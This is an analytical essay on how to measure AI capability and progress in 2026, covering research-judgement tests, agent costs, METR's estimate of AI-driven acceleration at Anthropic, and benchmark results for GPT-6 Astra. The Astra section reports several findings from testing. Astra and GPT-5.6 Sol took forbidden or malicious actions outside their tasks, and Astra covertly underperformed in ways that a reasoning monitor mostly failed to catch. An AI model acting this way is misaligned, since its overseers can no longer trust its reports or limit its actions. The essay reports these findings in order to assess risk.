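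Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, matching the labels 60% of the time at maximum effort and 48% at low effort. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. It looks worse than the human figure. However, the labels reflect which proposals researchers like, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones they would have learned more from.

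### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, using a method they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

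Using the original authors avoids some weaknesses of ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 65% of the time.

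The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two rejections are weak evidence on their own, because two ordinary submissions would both be rejected 56% of the time at an acceptance rate of 25%. The low scores and the reviewers' reasons are more informative. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. They presented these weak negative results as real findings.

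The deadline does not seem to explain the agents' shortcomings, even though the authors had spent months on their questions. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and both stopped with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers rejected every draft and raised many of the problems that the authors later noticed, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

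Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They acknowledge both biases but consider the papers unambiguously poor. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a bad scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause of them.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own research questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so their acceptance ratings are weak evidence. According to the paper, such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

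### How the results fit together

The four main tests asked for different kinds of judgement:

| Test | What the model had to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's argument scoring | Ratings of existing arguments | Worse than humans |
| TASTE | A choice between two research proposals | 60% agreement with the labels, against 77% for researchers |
| Shadow evaluations | Hypotheses, a standard of evidence and a finished paper | Both papers rejected |
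| METR's evaluation design | Something worth measuring and a way to measure it | None useful, though the best models are borderline |

The results come from different models, so they can't show which of these tasks is hardest. Fable 5 scored highest on TASTE, the shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's borderline rating is for newer models such as Opus 5.5.

*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what to pursue, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. Tactics should be easier to learn from results, because each experiment helps the agent choose the next one. Designing an evaluation is much more strategic, because even a technically perfect evaluation is worthless if it measures something nobody needs to know. But agents have trouble with tactics too. OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments, according to TechRadar, and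 the agents in the shadow evaluations tested good ideas on poor data.

A task that software can mark may still require invention. An agent can use a score to check whether a new method is better, but the score gives little help in thinking of one. It helps most when good ideas are close to the starting point or when trying one takes few resources.

A model that can come up with new ideas in a speed contest may still not get far on a problem where each attempt takes a lot of resources and most attempts fail. In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's Fable introduced new ideas, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. But each run takes so little compute that the testers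 could measure each solution 200 times.

In the shadow evaluations, the agents had feedback, much of it correct, but they didn't start again when it showed that their approach was failing. This suggests another gap, which better automatic reviewers wouldn't fix by themselves.

Current evidence supports both the sceptics' claim that judgement lags well behind coding and the optimists' claim that it is improving. It is much less clear whether progress on checkable tasks is causing the improvement.

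### What would change people's minds

Sceptics should change their minds if agents start passing shadow evaluations about as often as people do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of them with newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Giving the same questions and six days to human researchers who haven't seen the original papers would help, as would hiding from reviewers which papers came from agents. If METR's staff routinely used evaluations that a model had designed, that would also be strong evidence.

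At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons will be ten times longer in a year. If the best models are still borderline at designing evaluations by then, despite serious attempts to get better work out of them, it will be hard to argue that getting better at coding also improves judgement.

A more direct experiment would be to train a copy of a model only on automatically marked tasks, then have experts compare research plans from the copy and the original without knowing which model wrote them. If the trained copy's plans were better, the skill would have carried over. If plans improved only after training on expert ratings, judgement would be learnable but would need its own human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect. AI companies are best placed to run this experiment because they have the models from before and after each stage of training.

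Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because expert marking doesn't scale well. *Benchmarking real work* proposes a way to make marking take less of experts' time. An engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough plan before starting a job. Afterwards, an AI turns these into a task with marking criteria. The engineer then checks the criteria or grades an agent's attempt directly, which is quick because they have just done the same work. This method would produce many more hard-to-verify tasks, but only from jobs that someone had already decided were worth doing.

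## Whether agents are approaching a limit

Agents may be weak at judgement because developers haven't yet worked out how to train it, or because the methods behind today's agents can't produce much more improvement. In the second case, agents are close to a limit. Progress could stop even if better agents were still possible. If each further gain cost ten times as much as the last, eventually nobody could pay for the next one.

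### Rising costs

METR keeps spending on a model until more spending stops helping, so its time horizons show what the model can do at almost any price. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculates that price as an hourly rate that can be compared with wages, dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it.

Ord read the rates off a METR chart and found that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of around 45 minutes. On two-hour tasks it cost $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time. Those failures roughly double the cost of each finished task.

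At these rates, GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. A task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. If that pattern had continued, a single attempt at a 40-hour task would have cost around $4 million.

New models get around this because they can do longer tasks before their costs rise sharply. Ord found moderate evidence that each new model still costs more per hour at its own horizon than the last one did. But that evidence comes from only a few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that could have been several times too high.

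Later results on cost are mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for $251, and Epoch AI thought the same work would take an engineer at least two weeks. That is at most about $3 per hour of human work, far below GPT-5's rate on two-hour tasks, but gotree was an unusually well-specified job. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where the agents had to find new improvements, none was better value than a person at budgets above about $3,300. Cost therefore looks like a more serious obstacle for research than for well-specified programming.

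Larger budgets also account for some of the progress on tests, as McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath. These gains would slow once users stopped increasing their budgets, even if developers kept improving the models.

Training has a similar problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by only about 11%. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who thought that developers might manage a model 100 times larger every three years. At that pace, each halving of the error would take nine years. That is slow progress for so much computing power, but these figures don't measure how much a given drop in error helps an agent. A small drop could be enough for it to finish a long job instead of losing track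 of it.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

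The steady rise is evidence against acceleration, but it doesn't show a limit. If Google DeepMind had to spend more and more to keep the rate steady, that would support the cost argument, and the company's explanation for Argon's score is consistent with such rising spending.

The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, help from AI may be keeping progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it gave figures.

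### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence against a nearby limit is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had thought a marked speed-up unlikely because research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends on growth in computing power. Some other input would have had to grow a great deal to offset these constraints.

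According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

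The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
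| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, but Anthropic allowed it to publish only the test scores.

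Distances on an index depend on the choice of scale, so "twice as fast" is less exact than it sounds. But every figure in the table is above 1, and so is Ord's, so there is no sign in these figures that Anthropic is slowing down on the kind of task the index covers.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice. The 80% figure is very uncertain, partly because estimates from the company's employees were of little use. In informal Slack polls, they put their speed-up from the latest model as high as 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and one person working faster doesn't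 speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's findings about bottlenecks matter more to the question of a limit than the exact speed-up does. METR looked for shortages of training compute, compute for experiments, data and algorithmic improvements, and saw no evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the result.

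METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of various bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other companies speed up, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement without being able to check it. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

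Anthropic has since accepted part of the conclusion. In its August risk report, it put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later said, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it had passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, a claim based partly on what it expected from its next models.

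### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems can show whether agents are stuck at the level of their human teachers, but most tests use problems that people have already solved. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size, and many other results depended on it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The VP versus VNP problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, came the same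 month.

These results rule out existing human knowledge as a ceiling on agents' ability, at least in mathematics. Memorisation can't explain them, because no proofs existed beforehand. Marking errors aren't a serious worry for the two computer-science results, since both came with versions that a proof-checking program can verify.

These proofs are weaker evidence about agents in general. Proving a theorem is close to an ideal checkable task, so success at it is little evidence that an agent could run a laboratory. The companies also announce their successes without listing all the problems their models failed to solve. A model that solved three of the five famous problems it attempted would be much more reliable than one that solved three of 500.

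The results do show that test scores can miss large advances. Rodriguez reports that METR found AI's mathematics scores weren't improving much faster than before, even as AI began solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

### Why a trend line cannot settle the question

Growth that is heading for a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then bends. Let *E* be the value that pure exponential growth would have reached and *K* the ceiling. The standard S-curve has the value:

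L = E ÷ (1 + E/K), which rearranges to L/E = 1 − L/K

An S-curve is below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has already reached. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below.

Suppose the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and current methods can never get beyond 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months in the early part of the curve, the two paths would look like this:

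| Months from now | Horizon on the S-curve | Horizon on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 44 hours |
| 6 | 104 hours | 141 hours |
| 12 | 211 hours | 448 hours |
| 24 | 367 hours | 4,515 hours |

The S-curve and the exponential now differ by about four hours, or 17 days of growth. That gap is too small to detect, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Growth rates don't help much either. At 100 hours, only two doublings below the ceiling, the S-curve's doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to 4.8, which is still within METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

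More careful curve fitting has the same weakness. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. This is a good way to detect whether progress has already changed speed, but it can't detect a future slowdown, because an S-curve and an exponential make almost the same predictions until the ceiling is close.

People can also read too much into a sudden rise. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Claude Mythos Preview's jump on the capability index into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's November update put the horizon of newer models at about one working week, so 87 hours was probably too high.

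### What a slowdown would look like

A real slowdown should show up in several measures at once, because each of them can mislead in its own way.

If agents were approaching a limit, the doubling time of their time horizons would lengthen over several generations of models, on a test that still had plenty of tasks the best models failed. One disappointing release would not be enough evidence. Each new model would also need a larger budget to beat the last, and the price of matching last year's best performance would stop falling.

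If agents were reaching a limit, their performance in the workplace would also have to stop improving. For example, their success rate on a fixed sample of real requests would level off, even with better scaffolds. AI companies' unreleased models would also stop improving on public ones. A pause in releases is weaker evidence, because a company may hold back a strong model for safety or commercial reasons.

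Revenue is harder to interpret. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up. Revenue growth could also slow while models kept improving, if a fast-growing company ran out of customers.

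Companies could also slow down on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If companies did that, capability charts might flatten just as they would near a technical limit. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power and research effort the companies were still putting in to tell the two apart.

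By these standards, there is no general slowdown at the end of 2026. Time horizons are growing quickly, OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research jobs between March and October, and Anthropic's unreleased models are better than its public ones. A limit remains most plausible in cost, because nobody has published a consistent series of what the best agents cost to run at their full horizons.

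### How earlier predictions turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a bit less than 20 hours, and Cotra added some room for recent acceleration. The 20th and 80th percentiles of the forecast were 15 and 40 hours.

METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. On 5 March, about seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed instead that their horizon would be over 100 hours. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours, or a week's work, in early September, it was already well above 24 hours, and the trend would put the best models at roughly 85 hours by the end of December. Whether they will pass 100 by then is still unclear.

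The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar mistake. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said after METR's report that his estimate was seriously wrong.

Predictions of a slump have been less accurate. In November 2024, TIME's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* quoted Marcus as saying that AI companies had "hit a wall", after reports of diminishing returns from larger models. In February 2025, GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people. GPT-5 then used less computing power than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer reported that this seemed to confirm headlines saying that scaling was dead.

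OpenAI has since published figures on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. So the sceptics were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. But the 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5, because developers had found cheaper ways to improve models, especially by training them to reason.

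Pretraining then started improving again with GPT-5.3, with a large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the comparison. If the figures are roughly right, though, the flat stretch was temporary. Transformer had reported two reasons to expect a pause: companies didn't have enough chips for a much larger training run, and other methods offered better value at the time.

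One method can reach its limit while agents keep improving. Overall progress could be a series of S-curves, with a new method taking over as the old one levels off. Progress would then end only if developers ran out of new methods, and a chart of past progress can't show how many are left.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project now expects very rapid progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so this forecast and METR's findings shouldn't count as two fully independent arguments against a limit.

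Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, a much lower bar than beating top experts at nearly everything.

Ord's cost argument leads to a more sceptical but undated forecast. Ord expects the most capable agents to become impractically expensive when they first reach a new time horizon, so that practical uses fall further behind METR's trend. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's workplace data offers some early support, since it suggests that the gap between real work and benchmarks is growing, but it can't show whether cost is the reason. A better test would compare the price of the same real jobs across several generations of agents, and AI companies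 already have most of the records needed.

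## Placing one model: GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it called Astra the world's most intelligent model. Several outside organisations have since tested Astra and got conflicting results, which makes it a good model to practise on.

### Eight steps

1. *Choose the sense of "top end".* Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and OpenAI gave it the highest named level on its own scale of cyber risk. It was not a limit of progress, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on the Artificial Analysis index within three months. Whether it was ever the best available model depends on the kind of work.

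2. *Name the domain.* In OpenAI's launch figures, Astra scored 41.4% on the business workflows of AutomationBench, ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 led by 65.0% to 57.2%.

3. *Fix the success rate.* SRE-Bench asks agents to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure applies only to someone who can tell which attempt worked.

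4. *Record the scaffold, budget and date.* On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with one that keeps it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The second run cost $19,000, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The date matters because leads are short. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on AutomationBench.

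5. *State the lower bound.* A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular's FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so Astra can do at least those 86.

6. *Ask whether any upper bound exists.* Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven "Elite" challenges. That is a weak upper bound, because a model that succeeds on 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in twenty. OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds, since a better scaffold or a longer run might get more out of the model.

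7. *Compare rivals on the same test.* ExploitGym asks agents to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. Astra managed 42.4% and Fable 5.1 managed 30.4%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Other comparisons are impossible because OpenAI's launch table has gaps. It lists no Anthropic or Google score for the newest version of ExploitBench, for example.

8. *Check for cheating and underperformance.* OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden route to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. AISI got a less reassuring result in simulated challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, although this fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

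Underperformance is harder to rule out. OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and hide it, then had an AI monitor read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming. Before the launch, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, but in November OpenAI reported that the model had covertly underperformed on some safety research. A low score from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than a low score from Sol.

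### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests a much wider range of work than most agent benchmarks. A Berkeley team led by computer scientist Dawn Song built it with more than 250 industry experts, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. Its 1,490 professional tasks cover 55 subfields in 13 industry groups, which the team took from the US government's classification of occupations.

In the first results, the best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, passed 26.2% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, the average across all models and scaffolds was 2.6%. Results varied by field, from above 60% in computational mathematics and agriculture to below 30% in visual media and education.

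At its launch, Astra scored 59.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (55.5%), GPT-5.6 Sol (53.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (48.7%). OpenAI gave no score for Fable 5.1, which was probably the strongest rival. If the models attempted all 1,490 tasks, Astra's lead of 3.8 points over Opus 5 is barely larger than chance would explain. Some versions of the exam use a subset of 122 tasks, on which a lead that small would be very weak evidence that Astra is better.

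AnotherWrapper's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) shows Astra still in first place on 21 October. GPT-6 Sol was second with 56.4%, at a fifth of Astra's price per token, which would make it the better choice for many buyers.

By mid-November, the top score on the leaderboard in LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* was 75.8, but on a different version of the exam. That version had 122 tasks and a five-hour limit, and it averaged the marks for each task instead of counting passes. An agent that meets 80% of the criteria on every task would score 80 under that rule, but zero if only perfect work counted. LLM Reference also warns against comparing results from the exam's two modes. So the 75.8 doesn't show that another model has overtaken Astra, and the rise from 26.2% to 59.3% may not be a like-for-like comparison either.

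The Artificial Analysis index gives a cleaner comparison with newer models. On version 5, Astra scored 57 in October. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Fable 5.2 also reached 51.4% on AutomationBench, ten percentage points above Astra's launch score.

### Five measures of the same model

| Measure | Result for GPT-6 Astra | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
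| OpenAI's system card | "Critical" for cybersecurity | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected software without guidance | How many other protected systems it could break into |
| METR's estimate | Tasks of about one working week | It can finish some very long, well-specified tasks | Its exact time horizon, and how it does on work that needs judgement |
| AISI's Zero Energy network | Success in all 11 completed runs | It can take over one hardened network with no defenders | Whether it could get in from outside, or past people watching for intruders |
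| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 57 | It ranks below GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on a broad mix of tests | How much a gap of 5 or 8 points matters in practice |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | It can do professional tasks in many fields | Which fields it fails in, and whether its lead at launch was real |

METR's figure is rough, because most of the human times behind it are themselves estimates, as Faisal notes.

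### Why the rows disagree

Astra could fail two in five of the exam's tasks and still show no weaknesses in the UK result, because the two tests average over different kinds of work. Suppose an agent always succeeds in 33 of the exam's 55 subfields and always fails in the other 22. If each subfield has the same number of tasks, the agent scores 60% on the exam and 100% on any test that covers only its good subfields. Astra is unlikely to be that uneven, but hacking is one of its strongest fields, and Zero Energy tests only hacking.

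The index has the opposite bias. Its current version has no dedicated hacking test, so a big improvement in hacking would barely change it. At launch, the index, then at version 4.1.1, also barely reflected a large improvement in scientific computing. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 61.2 on the index, just above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and below three Claude models, but it scored 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks where Sol scored 22.4%.

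The testers also used different versions of Astra. With OpenAI's standard safeguards on, which stop the model from helping with most attacks, it completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security defenders, it completed 92%. AISI tested a version with safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't use, so its result helps in judging how dangerous the model could be but not in deciding whether to buy it.

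Well-defined tasks are also easier than an office job, even for models better than GPT-6 Astra. Hong found that neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and OpenAI's records of delegated research show that agents did well on some tasks and badly on others.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Most placements affect only a model's reputation, but AI companies also tie safety precautions to certain capability levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model rated "High" could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. A model rated "Critical" could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human involvement.

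OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. Because of the cybersecurity rating, OpenAI had to protect the model even inside the company. It encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored everything the model did with tools, and paused any work that didn't meet the new rules.

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

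OpenAI's main evidence comes from tests on real software. Experts supervised Astra for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra had the source code, standard security tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it broke out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, within 12 hours, it found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

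Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may be compatible, because OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI gave the model a great deal of time and many subagents. A failure in one test also doesn't disprove a success in another.

The first condition's wording is a bigger problem for the rating. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, so a strict reader could say that OpenAI's published tests don't meet it. The browser attack fits the second condition better, which sets no minimum number, although breaking into a browser is only part of a typical cyberattack. AISI's December result came closer to a complete attack because Astra took over a whole simulated company network, though it started with more access than AISI had intended.

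OpenAI's rating still seems reasonable. It limits what the company can sell and to whom, though it may also help advertise the model as powerful. If the rating is too high, some legitimate security researchers lose time, but if it were too low, people could use the model to attack systems that millions rely on.

A lower bound can't establish that Astra is *below* a level, so that claim needs different evidence. For biology, OpenAI took two useful precautions. On the tests for High, it counted refusals as correct answers, which raised Astra's score on one set of laboratory questions from 63% to 90%, above the experts' 80%. On the four tests for Critical, it also reported results from a version of the model trained not to refuse, which met none of the thresholds. That version's best result on predicting whether coronaviruses could enter cells was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI admits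 these thresholds were hard to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The evidence on self-improvement is thinner. Astra found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the company's threshold for High. With so few bugs, its true success rate could be from about 63% to 88%. OpenAI admits that it might not notice if the model deliberately underperformed, which matters most for this rating because it depends on the model's failures being genuine.

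### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for self-improvement depends on the whole company's progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

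In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. In November, after METR's investigation, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold, as thezvi reports, and Anthropic later agreed.

Anthropic's August estimate of the speed-up was just under two and METR's was about two (plausibly 1.3 to 3), so the disagreement was mainly about what "two years of progress in one" means.

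It could refer to the current rate. In that case, METR's best estimate is right at the threshold, and the relevant evidence is how fast test scores are rising now.

It could instead refer to a completed year. 80,000 Hours describes a sudden change around October 2025, after which scores rose about twice as fast. On that account, Anthropic had completed its two years of progress by October 2026. If the rate had climbed steadily from normal to double over those twelve months, Anthropic would have made only a year and a half of progress.

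The threshold could also count only the speed-up that AI causes. If progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, as METR's guess about AI's share implies, AI has made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold. METR would need good evidence about causes to settle the question on this reading, and Anthropic removed most of that part of METR's report from the public version.

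Whether Anthropic must act also depends on the burden of proof. A range of 1.3 to 3 isn't enough if it must first be confident that it has crossed the line, but an estimate just below two was already enough in August if it must act as soon as it can't rule out having crossed. The second rule is safer, because a company can't measure a change in its rate of progress until the change has lasted for some time. If the rate had doubled, six months spent confirming it would add as much progress as a year did before.

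OpenAI's cyber threshold avoids this delay because it concerns what one model can do, and a few days of testing can show that a model has reached it. Determining whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold takes months of private company records rather than a test of a single model, so outsiders can check the answer only if the company gives them access.
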